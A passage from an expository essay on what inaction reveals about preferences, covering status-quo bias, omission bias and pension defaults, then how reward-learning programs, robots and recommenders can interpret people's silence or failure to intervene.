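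Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will become more intelligent than they were before the disaster, because the therapy is permanent. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to poison the water again to keep intelligence where it is. But leaving the water alone would give people the same higher intelligence as using the therapy without any disaster. Someone who would welcome that result after the poisoning therefore has a strong reason to welcome it now.

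The example separates the current level of intelligence from whatever happens if nobody intervenes, two meanings of "status quo" that usually coincide. When the chemical is about to disappear, people can keep the current level only by acting. Their answer also accounts for transition costs, risk and changes to who they are, since letting intelligence rise would involve all of these.

The test does not always support change. If a drug could make everyone four inches taller, people might reasonably refuse it, because buildings and clothes are made for people's current heights. They might also take a drug to prevent everyone from shrinking, then stop once the threat had passed.

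Someone could still accept the therapy after the disaster and refuse it today without being mistaken about the consequences. She may think it right to act to prevent harm but wrong to alter people merely to improve them. Bostrom and Ord set such principles aside because their tests concern only consequences. An observer can't set them aside so easily, because a person who holds them may do nothing even when she thinks acting would have a better result.

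### Keeping what is already valuable

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought it was often right to favor existing things. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. His reasons include that a valuable thing matters as the particular thing it is, not only for how much value it holds, and that people have special relationships with particular things. He also suggests, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given.

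*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the idea with a family that has an old, arthritic dog called Jessie. A friend offers them a puppy that would be friendlier and play more with the children, but they would have to put Jessie down. On Cohen's view, they have reason to keep Jessie even if the puppy would be a better pet. But if Jessie were blind, deaf and in pain, it might be right to replace her, though the family should still regret losing her.

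A family's decision to keep Jessie, who is old and arthritic, reveals a preference for keeping this dog, not a general preference for old dogs over puppies. If the family had no dog, it would probably choose the puppy.

Critics accept that people feel this way but dispute what it shows. *Question of conservatism*, a 2008 post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, notes that people would not wish for a world where they had even better relationships with completely different people. The post treats this as a fortunate distortion of preferences that does not justify a general principle of keeping existing things. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who judge actions only by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value.

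Pugh and colleagues also think that much of the reason to preserve something comes from its history. They imagine that Michelangelo could make a better statue by destroying his *David* and reusing the material. Most people would want to keep *David*. But if he had just finished a different statue and immediately had a better idea, there would be much less reason to stop him from destroying it.

This makes Cohen's argument a poor explanation of most default effects in pensions. A new employee has no history with a contribution rate that the personnel department picked for her last month, and she has little reason to cherish a rate of 3 percent of salary. The argument is more plausible for a tenant who stays in the apartment where she raised her children, or a patient who keeps the same doctor for twenty years.

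### When a preference for the status quo is rational

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) uses "status quo bias" for any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, whether or not the preference is a mistake. He argues that this tendency is sometimes fully rational.

Part of Nebel's argument concerns theories on which nothing is worth wanting except as a means to satisfying our preferences. Economists often rely on such theories, which let them criticize a preference only for failing a general requirement, such as being well informed. But people may still prefer the status quo when they have more information. Nebel argues that calling the preference arbitrary doesn't help either, because that means nothing about the two options justifies preferring one of them, and on these theories the features of the options never justify a preference.

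Nebel thinks some things are worth wanting for their own sake, but he does not claim that the status quo is always one of them. He imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right, with new road signs, new habits and no accidents. Many people would see no reason to refuse just because the British drive on the left now. The status quo matters when a change would destroy something valuable, as Cohen's principle implies.

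That principle partly answers the reversal test. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence can reply that either change would damage existing ways of life. She does not have to believe that the present level is best. The damage gives her some reason to refuse, but the benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh it.

Nebel also considers people whose preferences reverse with their circumstances. Someone might prefer *x* to *y* while she has *x*, and *y* to *x* while she has *y*. She would contradict herself if she held both preferences at once, but she holds them at different times, so she can be consistent at each time. In the electricity survey, a customer could value reliable service more than low rates while she had reliable service, and low rates more while she had low rates.

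Goldin and Reck ask what share of people who follow a default "really" prefer an option. That question has no answer for someone who prefers whichever option she already has, because their method assumes that the default does not change which outcome a person prefers. Knowing that she wants to keep what she has is still useful for deciding whether to take it away, but not for deciding what to give someone who has neither option.

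Nebel warns that people can use conservatism to rationalize keeping the status quo too often, especially when it involves injustice. He discusses the economist Amartya Sen's example of a dominated housewife who adjusts her desires to her situation. Nebel thinks a preference for being dominated is irrational, because domination gives her reasons to want to escape it. Her long acceptance is therefore poor evidence of what is good for her, even if she would sincerely say she is content.

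### Reluctance to act

Keeping the status quo usually requires no action, so apparent attachment to it may be a reluctance to act. When people favor a harmful omission over a less harmful action, psychologists call it omission bias. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, report that they had separated reluctance to act from attachment to the status quo in other experiments, by describing situations in which the status quo would change unless someone acted. They found that the difference between acting and not acting mattered, but preserving the status quo did not.

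In their vaccination study, participants imagined having a one-year-old child during a flu epidemic. Without a vaccine, 10 in 10,000 children would die of flu. The vaccine prevented flu completely but could have fatal side effects. Participants marked the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate.

A parent who cared only about her child's survival should accept any rate below 10. The average limit was about 5.5 in the basic version, which had 20 participants, and about 5.8 when Ritov and Baron asked about a law requiring vaccination. In another version, the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed to prevent flu, so any vaccinated children who died would die of the disease. The average limit rose to about 7. People accepted more deaths when the vaccine did not cause them, but the limit was still below 10, so reluctance to cause a death can't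 be the whole explanation.

Suppose a parent thinks a death she causes is *k* times as bad as one she fails to prevent. She vaccinates as long as *k* times the vaccine's death rate is no more than 10. If the highest rate she accepts is 5.5, then *k* = 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8.

Now suppose the vaccine's death rate is 7 in 10,000 and she refuses it, leaving her child with a 10 in 10,000 risk of death. She almost certainly doesn't prefer the higher risk, though an analyst who looked only at outcomes would have to conclude that she does. If a nurse had already vaccinated the child without asking, she might be relieved. Her refusal reveals a preference about what she does, and a weaker preference, or none, about what happens.

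Ritov and Baron consider this preference a mistake when the person knows the consequences of both choices. Every child would be safer with the vaccine, so each would presumably want the parent to act. In their view, a parent who refuses the vaccine in order to avoid regret is putting her own feelings ahead of the child's life.

But many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and they may still believe this after seeing the numbers. Nebel gives the example of a man who could save two drowning strangers only by taking a lifebuoy from his mother, who would then drown. Nebel thinks the world in which the man lets the strangers die may be better overall, partly because the man acts rightly in it. If so, the value of an outcome can depend partly on how it comes about, and a person who declines to act may be responding to something that matters.

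Omission bias is also less widespread than the average limit suggests. Ritov and Baron say that most participants in these studies showed no bias, though a substantial minority did. *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* critiques this research and presents a new questionnaire study of undergraduates. It argues that earlier studies had not convincingly shown that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate, or that such reluctance would be a bias.

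*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a later meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, combined 49 effects from 21 samples. The average difference between how people treated actions and omissions was 0.45 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.14 to 0.77. There were some signs of publication bias, but the effect remained after most corrections for it. It was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. So people who blame others less for omissions won't necessarily favor omissions as strongly in their own choices, and pension files and donor registers record only those choices.

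Few employees can think they are harming anyone by returning a pension form, so this kind of reluctance probably explains little of the default effect in pensions. It may matter more when a relative has to approve an organ donation and does not want to be the person who allowed the surgery.

### How much of the burden counts

Economists face the same dispute when they set a default, because they have to decide how far people's apparent reluctance to leave it should count toward their welfare. Goldin and Reck express this with two equations. Let *u(x)* be the value a person gets from option *x*, *d* the default and *x\** her favorite option. She behaves as if leaving the default costs her an amount *γ*, so she leaves only if

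*u(x\*)* − *u(d)* > *γ*.

Her welfare if she leaves is

*u(x\*)* − *πγ*,

where *π* is the share of the apparent cost that really makes her worse off. If leaving takes effort and she judges that effort correctly, *π* is 1. If she overestimates the effort, *π* is between 0 and 1. If she stays only because she never thinks about leaving, *π* is 0. Attachment to an existing arrangement could also be part of *γ*. Someone who agrees with Cohen would count it toward her welfare, while someone who thinks it is a mistake would not.

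Researchers can infer *u* and *γ* from people's choices, but not *π*, because people with the same *γ* behave the same way whatever its cause. Goldin and Reck find it hard to imagine a convincing test that would measure *π*. In their model, "passive" people include both those who never look at the options and those who compare them all and settle on the default.

An invented example shows why *π* matters for policy. Suppose 100 employees each behave as if leaving the default costs $1,000. The most popular contribution rate is ideal for 70 of them, and the other 30 would each be $400 better off at a different rate. If the employer makes the popular rate the default, everyone stays and the 30 lose a total of $12,000. If it makes everyone choose, they all get their ideal rate, but each bears a real cost of *π* × $1,000, or *π* × $100,000 in total. Making everyone choose is better only if *π*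 is below 12 percent, which means a real cost of less than $120 each.

Goldin and Reck did this calculation much more fully, using records from an American pension plan. In the February 2020 version of their paper, the threshold is 8 percent of the apparent cost, or about $160 for the median employee. If less than that is real, the best policy is to make employees choose, either by removing the default or by setting one that few people would tolerate. If more is real, the best policy is the default that the fewest employees leave, which at this firm was the contribution rate that earned the largest employer match. When enough of the apparent cost is real, making everyone choose is the worst policy.

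Those figures imply an apparent cost of about $2,000. Choukhmane's estimate of switching costs is much lower, which suggests this may be too high. A different estimate could change the threshold. The best policy also depends on whether employees choose well. If they would save too little, the case for making them choose is weaker, and a fairly high default becomes more attractive.

An earlier study by Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) seems to point the other way. They calculated the best default contribution rate under several explanations of why employees stay at the default, and according to Goldin and Reck, the best rate was quite stable across them. Goldin and Reck attribute this to the study mostly comparing different default rates. When an employer must set a default rate, the reason employees stay at it often makes little difference to which rate is best, but the reason matters much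 more when the employer can also require employees to choose for themselves.

Rough checks in Goldin and Reck's 2017 draft suggested that the real cost of choosing was low enough to favor requiring a choice. Goldin and Reck also note that an employer who is unsure about *π* should lean toward the default that few people leave. In the invented example, that policy loses $12,000 whatever *π* is, while making everyone choose could lose between $0 and $100,000.

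## How a reward learner can weigh doing nothing

The designer of a value learner has a narrower problem than an employer setting a default. The designer has to decide how far the program should shift its estimate of what a person wants when its data show that the person stayed with an option. Designers usually use a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying the prior odds of the first hypothesis against the second by this ratio gives the odds after the observation.

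### One omission and one switch

The designer can adapt the economists' simple model of switching, in which people leave the default only if they consider the alternatives. Suppose a person prefers either the default or a single alternative, and let *a* be the chance that she considers the choice in a given month. If she considers it and prefers the alternative, she switches with probability *s₁*, which may be well below 1 because switching takes effort. If she considers it and prefers the default, she switches with probability *s₀*, which is small but not zero because people sometimes misread a form.

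She therefore stays with probability 1 − *a* × *s₀* if she prefers the default, and 1 − *a* × *s₁* if she prefers the alternative. Staying favors the default by

(1 − *a* × *s₀*) / (1 − *a* × *s₁*).

Nobody switches without considering the choice, so *a* cancels when she switches. Switching favors the alternative by

(*a* × *s₁*) / (*a* × *s₀*) = *s₁* / *s₀*.

The designer needs to know how attentive people are in order to interpret staying, but not to interpret switching. The table uses *s₁* = 0.8 and *s₀* = 0.05, and assumes that each preference was equally likely at the start.

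| What she did | Chance that she considered the choice | Likelihood ratio | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 10% | 1.08 for the default | 52% that she prefers the default |
| Stayed | 50% | 1.6 for the default | 62% that she prefers the default |
| Stayed | 90% | 3.4 for the default | 77% that she prefers the default |
| Switched | Any | 16 for the alternative | 94% that she prefers the alternative |

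At *a* = 0.1, about 35 separate people staying provide as much evidence about what people like them want as one person switching. Even if a person definitely considered the choice, staying has a ratio of only 4.75 in this example, because one in five people who want to leave stay anyway.

The starting odds also matter. If nine in ten people are known to prefer the default, one month of staying at *a* = 0.1 raises the estimate from 90 percent to just under 91. A program could then assign a high probability that someone who stayed prefers the default, but nearly all of that probability would come from the starting odds for people in general.

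### A year of omissions

In a monthly panel, someone who keeps the default all year has done nothing twelve times. If she has an independent 10 percent chance of considering the choice each month, the designer can multiply the monthly likelihood ratios. This gives 1.08 to the twelfth power, or about 2.5, which corresponds to a 72 percent probability that she prefers the default.

But suppose that a tenth of people consider the choice every month and the rest never do. The first month's records would look the same as before, but the chance of staying all year is now

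0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95¹² = 0.954 for someone who prefers the default,

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2¹² = 0.900 for someone who prefers the alternative.

The ratio is 1.06, which gives an estimate of 51 percent. Nearly all attentive people who want to leave do so within two months, so later months add little beyond the fact that some people never look. The estimate falls slightly after the second month because a few attentive people who prefer the default leave by mistake. Without such mistakes, the estimate could never exceed 53 percent, however long she stayed.

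If the designer instead assumed that everyone reconsiders every month, the twelve ratios of 4.75 would multiply to about 130 million, and the program would conclude with near certainty that the employee who hadn't returned the pension form did not want a pension.

Most real groups probably fall somewhere between two cases. In the first, everyone has a fresh chance each month of looking at the alternative, and 63 percent of those who prefer it leave within a year. In the second, a fixed group never look, and only 10 percent of those who prefer the alternative leave within a year. Data on many people can help to show where a group falls between these cases. One person's record isn't enough to distinguish them, so the designer needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the economists' estimates of how often Medicare members look at other plans.

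### When the stakes affect attention

People who would gain by leaving may be more likely to look. Let *a₁* be the chance of considering the choice for someone who prefers the alternative, and *a₀* the chance for someone who prefers the default. Staying then favors the default by

(1 − *a₀* × *s₀*) / (1 − *a₁* × *s₁*),

and switching favors the alternative by

(*a₁* × *s₁*) / (*a₀* × *s₀*).

Attention no longer cancels out of the calculation when someone switches. If *a₀* is 0.1 and *a₁* is 0.5, the probability that a person who stays prefers the default is 62 percent instead of 52, and the probability that a person who switches prefers the alternative is 99 percent instead of 94.

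Staying can also be evidence of how strongly someone wants to leave. Imagine that a third of people prefer the default, a third would gain a little by leaving, and a third would gain a lot. Those with a lot to gain have a 90 percent chance of considering the choice, and everyone else has a 10 percent chance. If someone stays for a month, the probability that she had a lot to gain drops from 33 to 13 percent. The probability that she had a little to gain rises to 42 percent, and the probability that she prefers the default rises to 45 percent. Staying is therefore fairly good evidence against a strong wish to leave, but very poor evidence against a mild one.

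This works only if people notice what they have at stake, and falling ill did not clearly make the Medicare members more likely to look at other plans. A program that calculated the benefit of switching and assumed that attention rose with it would treat the inaction of someone who had just fallen ill as stronger evidence of their preferences than it is.

### Doing nothing as a choice from a set

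Researchers have a more general recipe for interpreting behavior. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human behavior, from giving instructions to pushing a robot away, as choices that roughly maximize reward. The designer specifies which options the person had and what each would have meant for the robot's behavior. The probability that she picks option *c* is then

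exp(*β* × *r(c)*) / (the sum of exp(*β* × *r*) over all her options),

where *r(c)* is the reward from the behavior that *c* leads to, and *β* measures how reliably she picks better options.

One example is a robot with an off switch. If the person presses the switch, the robot stays where it is, and if she does nothing, it carries on with its plan. So if she presses the switch, she would probably rather the robot stay still than carry out its plan.

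The formula treats doing nothing as evidence for the plan, as strong as pressing the switch is against it. Suppose that *β* is 1 and the plan is either 2 units better or 2 units worse than stopping. She presses the switch with a probability of 88 percent if the plan is worse and 12 percent if it is better, so either choice shifts the odds by a factor of 7.4, toward "worse" if she presses and toward "better" if she doesn't.

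That is right only if she was watching. If she was in another room, doing nothing was her only option, and the formula gives it a probability of 1 whatever the reward. A designer who thinks she was watching with probability *a* can average the two cases, which gives the same formula for staying as before, with *s₁* = 0.88 and *s₀* = 0.12. At *a* = 0.1, doing nothing has a ratio of only 1.08, while pressing the switch still has a ratio of 7.4.

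Jeon and colleagues warn that when nobody has listed the options, a designer may get them wrong, and the program may then infer a worse reward function. Lowering *β* to allow for inattention would not solve this, because the designer would have to set *β* at 0.04 to bring the ratio for doing nothing down to 1.08, and pressing the switch would then be equally weak evidence.

Their method for combining observations multiplies the separate probabilities, which assumes that the observations are independent once the reward is known. The figure of 72 percent for twelve months of staying depends on this assumption, which fails if the same people are inattentive every month.

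Jeon and colleagues also point out that someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct its movement or tell it what to do. They call this a "meta-choice" and suggest that a program could learn from it too. This omission should be more informative than most, because the person was evidently paying attention to the robot. But she may not have known that she could correct it.

### Why behavior alone cannot settle the weights

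The formula needs values for *a*, *s₁* and *s₀*, but a program can't learn them from behavior alone, however long it watches people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", which turns her wants into actions and includes her biases. Any reward function can fit any behavior, because one can always choose a planner that produces that behavior regardless of the reward.

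At least three descriptions fit the employee who never returned her pension form.

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To stay out | She does what she wants |
| To join | She always does the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She leaves forms blank whatever the reward |

More observations don't help, because the proof already assumes that the program has information on how she would act in every situation. Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to that length, so simplicity can't distinguish a person who wants something from one who wants the opposite and always acts against her own wishes. Extreme descriptions like those in the table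 are among the shortest. The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any description short.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that a realistic description of a person would be longer, because it would have to include how strong each bias is and when it applies. They also say that failing to reach a goal does not show that someone wanted to fail.

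The omission formula has an equivalent problem, because a designer could swap *s₁* and *s₀*. The formula would then imply that people who consider the choice usually leave the option they prefer and keep the one they don't. If the designer also swapped the shares of people with each preference, the records would be exactly as probable as before, but every conclusion about preferences would be reversed.

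Hardly anyone would accept the swapped version, but rejecting it requires an assumption about people that the records don't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They think people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

The assumption that *s₁* is larger than *s₀* seems safe. Choosing *a* is a more serious problem, because reasonable designers could disagree about it and reach very different conclusions from the same records. Even evidence from reminders helps only if the designer assumes that reminders don't change preferences.

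### Adding assumptions about mistakes

A designer can assume that people make a particular kind of mistake and let the program estimate how strongly it affects each person. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for present bias and false beliefs. In one example, a simulated person walks around a small map three times, eating twice at a donut store and once at a vegetarian café. A program that ignores present bias infers that the person prefers donuts. The paper's program gives a 59 percent probability that the person prefers the café, because it can attribute the donut store visits to a temptation that grows stronger near the store.

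Fifty-nine percent is not a firm conclusion, but it goes against a simple count of choices. Much of the evidence in examples like this comes from the route, because heading for the café and then turning off at the donut store suggests an abandoned plan. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people a route like this, after earlier trips that suggested the traveler liked the café. The participants rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation.

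An unreturned pension form usually gives little evidence of why the employee didn't return it. A program that allowed for present bias could include procrastination among the possible explanations, but it would have little reason to favor that over contentment with the default. If the employee had opened the form three times and closed it half finished, the program would have better evidence of procrastination.

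Another assumption is that people acting under uncertainty weigh the possible errors. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Under this assumption, the doctor treats the patient when the probability of a heart attack is at least *c*. The more the doctor worries about unnecessary treatment relative to missing a heart attack, the higher *c* is.

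If the doctor doesn't treat a patient who certainly isn't having a heart attack, an observer learns nothing about *c*, because every doctor would do the same. So even a fully considered omission can be uninformative if people with different preferences would all have made it. In the omission formula, *s₁* and *s₀* are then equal and the ratio is 1. But if the doctor doesn't treat a patient with a 30 percent chance of a heart attack, *c* must be above 0.3, which means the doctor considers unnecessary treatment at least three-sevenths as bad as a missed heart attack.

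Laidlaw and Russell prove that a program can estimate *c* to any desired precision if it observes enough borderline decisions. This is true even for some doctors who decide imperfectly, for example by ignoring part of the available information. But the program needs the probabilities, and the doctor must have considered each patient. Unlike a doctor on duty, who has to do so, an employee can ignore a pension form.

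People may also still be finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how much a program can infer from someone who starts with poor choices and improves, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. In one of their models, the average amount the person loses by not choosing the best option shrinks toward zero. A program can then copy her latest choice to find options nearly as good for her as the best one. The researchers prove that, on this assumption alone, no method can reliably work out how much she values all the options.

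In their other model, her estimates of the rewards become accurate over time, and she picks better options more often, following a formula like the one Jeon and colleagues use. A program can then recover much more, although some mathematical questions are still open. Someone who has only ever had the default may not fit either model. She has learned what the default is like but not how it compares with the alternative, so staying with it for a long time doesn't show that she has settled on the better option.

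### What people left intact

Other researchers have tried to learn from omissions without observing the person. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) reasoned that people have usually arranged a room to suit themselves before a robot arrives, so the robot could learn from what they have left undamaged.

Their program gets a single snapshot of a room, along with a description of how the room works, including what would break a vase. It doesn't know what the occupant, Alice, did earlier. It infers her preferences in three steps:

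1. For a possible reward function, simulate the ways Alice might have acted over a certain number of steps.
2. Add up the probabilities of all the simulated pasts that end with the room as it is now.
3. Adjust the reward function to make this total as large as possible, while also taking account of how plausible the function was to begin with.

The robot then combines the inferred reward function with whatever Alice has told it to do.

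In the main example, Alice tells the robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. A robot that follows only her instruction walks into the vase and breaks it. The program calculates that Alice would probably have broken the vase by now if she didn't care about it, so it infers that broken vases are bad, and the robot goes around. It also infers that Alice slightly likes carpets, but only because her likely routes happened to cross them.

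An inattentive employee keeps a pension plan's default, but an inattentive Alice would sooner or later break the vase, so an intact vase is evidence both that she was careful and that she wanted to keep it. Suppose that someone who doesn't care about the vase has a 10 percent chance of breaking it each time she crosses the room, and someone who does care never breaks it. After 20 crossings, the vase is about 8 times as likely to be intact if Alice cares about it than if she doesn't (1 / 0.9²⁰).

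If Alice's route never goes near the vase, the chance of her breaking it is zero and the ratio is 1, however often she crosses the room. Shah and colleagues tested this by moving the vase away from Alice's shortest route but leaving it in the robot's path. The program gave almost no weight to broken vases, and the robot broke one. The program was right to learn nothing from the intact vase, since Alice had never had occasion to break it, but the robot should not have treated this lack of evidence as a sign that she didn't care whether the vase broke.

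Two simpler methods avoided the faraway vase. One penalized any change to the room's recorded features, and the other penalized actions that made some future states unreachable. But neither kept a toy train running when Alice had not asked for it and doing so meant using up a battery. The program that inferred her preferences did, because a battery was already missing and the train was still running.

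The robot also avoided the faraway vase when the program wasn't given Alice's starting point. The program then had to account for every possible starting point, including one from which her shortest route would have gone through the vase. This gave the right result, but only because the program allowed for an opportunity that Alice had not had.

Shah and colleagues also varied how long the program assumed Alice had been acting. When the assumed period was too long, the program became more confident that she wanted to keep the vase. In another room, where she had picked two apples, it became less confident that she wanted apples, because in that time she could have picked many more.

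These rooms were small grids with relevant features the researchers chose by hand, so the results show that the method can work in principle, but not that it would work in a real home. In 2020, Jeon and colleagues included the method in their general recipe by treating the current state of the room as a choice among the states it could have been in. Shah and colleagues mention a harder problem for more capable systems. People want the air to contain oxygen, but they did nothing to put it there, so a program that simulates human actions would not infer this preference.

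### What a trainer's silence means

A person teaching a program may respond to some of its actions and say nothing about others. Some early methods ignored this silence, while others counted it as a reward of zero. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that the meaning of silence depended on the trainer. Many dog trainers give treats for correct behavior and rarely punish mistakes, so a dog that gets no treat from them has probably done something wrong.

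In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) describe online studies in which volunteers taught an animated dog to chase rats away from a field. The researchers classified the training sessions by how the trainer responded.

| Trainer's usual behavior | Sessions | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards correct actions but rarely punishes mistakes | 125 | The action was wrong |
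| Responds to both | 93 | Little either way |
| Punishes mistakes but rarely rewards correct actions | 6 | The action was right |
| Rarely responds to either | 3 | Little either way |

A program that always interpreted silence as approval would have been right about the trainer's habits in only 6 of 227 sessions. In more than half of the 227 sessions, silence was a sign of disapproval.

Their model allows for trainers who misjudge an action. Suppose that a trainer misjudges 20 percent of actions, and stays silent after 10 percent of those she thinks are right and 90 percent of those she thinks are wrong. The probability of silence is

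0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 after a correct action,

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74 after a wrong one.

Silence therefore favors a mistake by about 2.8. For a trainer with the opposite habit, it favors a correct action by the same amount.

In the first study, the researchers' program learned the whole task in 53 percent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 percent for two programs that treated feedback as a numerical reward. Its advantage came from treating rewards and punishments as messages about whether an action was correct. It learned nothing from silence, because it assumed that trainers were equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong actions.

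The second study compared this program with one that worked out each trainer's habits. The new program used explicit feedback to learn which actions were right in some situations, measured how often the trainer had stayed silent after those actions, and used this to interpret silence elsewhere. It learned the whole task in 50 percent of sessions, compared with 23 percent for the earlier program. This is better evidence for interpreting silence, although only 26 of the 43 users completed any training.

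The researchers recruited people for the first two studies from dog-training groups, which partly explains the pattern they found. In three later studies with paid online workers, trainers responded to both right and wrong actions in about 86 percent of the sessions analyzed, and mainly used rewards in 11 percent. A program that had learned from dog trainers what silence means would have misread many of these workers.

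Designers can also tell trainers how the program will interpret silence. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, asked 26 volunteers to judge moves in recorded Pac-Man games. The volunteers stayed silent about 30 percent of the time. At first they received no guidance about silence. The researchers then told half of them that it would count as approval and the other half that it would count as criticism. A program then learned to play with the help of their judgments.

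| What teachers knew about silence | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 462 | 413 |
| It counts as criticism | 459 | 410 |
| It counts as approval | 447 | 371 |
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |

Telling people that silence meant approval made their judgments less useful, perhaps because they stopped marking good moves. So a rule that makes silence easier to interpret can also make people give explicit feedback less often.

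The meaning of silence can also change during training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes a strategy in which the trainer gradually stops praising an action as the program adopts it. Silence on the first day might then mean the action was wrong, while silence after a week of praise means it is still right. A program that estimated one fixed meaning for silence would start to unlearn what it had been doing correctly.

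Trainers in these studies were also watching the program, which people outside a laboratory may not do. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), which used facial reactions to teach a program, acknowledges that people in real settings, unlike its observers, are often busy with their own tasks. A blank face could then mean that someone is thinking about something else.

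### Robots that people can interrupt

In some robot training, a person watches the robot and takes over when something goes wrong. Many methods learn only from these interventions. Others, such as IWR and Sirius, also use the robot's uninterrupted actions as examples to imitate, but weight them differently from the person's own actions.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, instead model why the person does not step in. They give the example of a robot moving toward a jar at the edge of a counter. Someone is more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because more is at stake. She also has to predict what the robot will do, since she must decide before it acts. In their model, the chance that she intervenes is

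Φ(value of her action − expected value of the robot's action − *c*),

where *c* is the effort of taking over and Φ is the S-shaped curve that gives the probability of falling below a given point on a bell curve.

Suppose the effort of stepping in, *c*, is 1. She steps in with a probability of 16 percent if the robot's action is as good as hers and 84 percent if it is 2 units worse, so she is 5.3 times as likely not to step in when the robot's action is as good. If *c* rises to 3, that ratio drops to 1.2. The ratio for stepping in, which favors the robot's action being worse, rises from 5.3 to nearly 120, because hardly anyone would make that effort without a good reason. Effort and inattention both make not stepping in weaker evidence, but only effort makes stepping in stronger evidence.

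Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the method on a robot arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The robot could not do this at first, but after four rounds of three attempts each, which a person could interrupt, it succeeded 80 percent of the time. The other methods they tested improved little. The method also did well in simulations, but the simulated people intervened according to the same model that was built into the program, so those results provide little evidence about real people.

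Ten people then supervised the robot and took over about 30 to 40 percent of the time. The model predicted these interventions more accurately than both a rule that always predicted no intervention and a neural network trained on earlier rounds. This supports the model's account of effort and stakes, at least for people supervising one robot on one task.

The model accounts only for the current moment, although people may wait to see whether a robot recovers from a mistake. It also assumes that they can predict the robot's actions accurately. Someone who wrongly expects the robot to stop before it reaches the jar might not intervene, and the program would then count her inaction as approval.

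The model has no separate term for whether the person is looking. This may matter little in a short experiment where the participant's job is to watch the robot, but a person at home might watch it only 30 percent of the time. With *c* at 1, her failure to step in would then favor the robot's action by a factor of about 1.3 instead of 5.3. If the robot also recorded whether she was in the room and facing it, the designer could give more weight to the moments when she had a real chance to intervene.

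## Silence in the logs of recommenders and AI assistants

Recommenders, which are software that estimates what people like, can have much more inaction to learn from than a robot supervised by a person. A television viewer passes over thousands of programs a month, and the company providing the service may use all of them to estimate the viewer's tastes. Recommenders learn mostly from implicit feedback, meaning behavior such as watching, clicking and buying, because it is much more plentiful than ratings.

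### Programs nobody watched

Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, built a recommender from the records of about 300,000 set-top boxes. About 17,000 programs aired during the four weeks they studied. Someone who didn't watch a program may have disliked it, never heard of it or been out that evening. The researchers couldn't drop the unwatched programs, because the remaining data would have been almost all apparent likes.

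They therefore gave every pair of viewer and program two numbers. The first was a preference, set at 1 if the viewer had watched the program and 0 if not. The second was the confidence they had in that preference. In the simplest version, where *r* is the number of times the viewer watched the program,

confidence = 1 + 40 × *r*.

A program watched once has a confidence of 41, compared with 1 for an unwatched program. But the average viewer had watched only about 107 of the 17,000 programs. If each of those counted as one full viewing, the unwatched programs would still have nearly four times as much total weight as the watched ones.

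To test the method, Hu and colleagues ranked programs for each viewer, then checked the positions of the programs that viewer newly watched the following week. A random ranking would place these programs 50 percent of the way down the list on average. Ranking by popularity placed them at 16.5 percent, the model without confidence levels at 10.5 percent, and the full model at 8.6 percent. Giving silence a low weight therefore helped predict what people would watch. The test didn't show which programs they disliked, because the researchers had no reliable data on that.

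Every unwatched program had the same low confidence, whether it was a famous series or something on an obscure channel at four in the morning. Liang, McInerney and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, instead estimated the chance that each person had come across each item. Suppose that a listener has a chance *μ* of having seen a track and would click on it with probability *s* if she had. If she hasn't clicked, the chance that she saw it is

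*μ*(1 − *s*) / (*μ*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *μ*).

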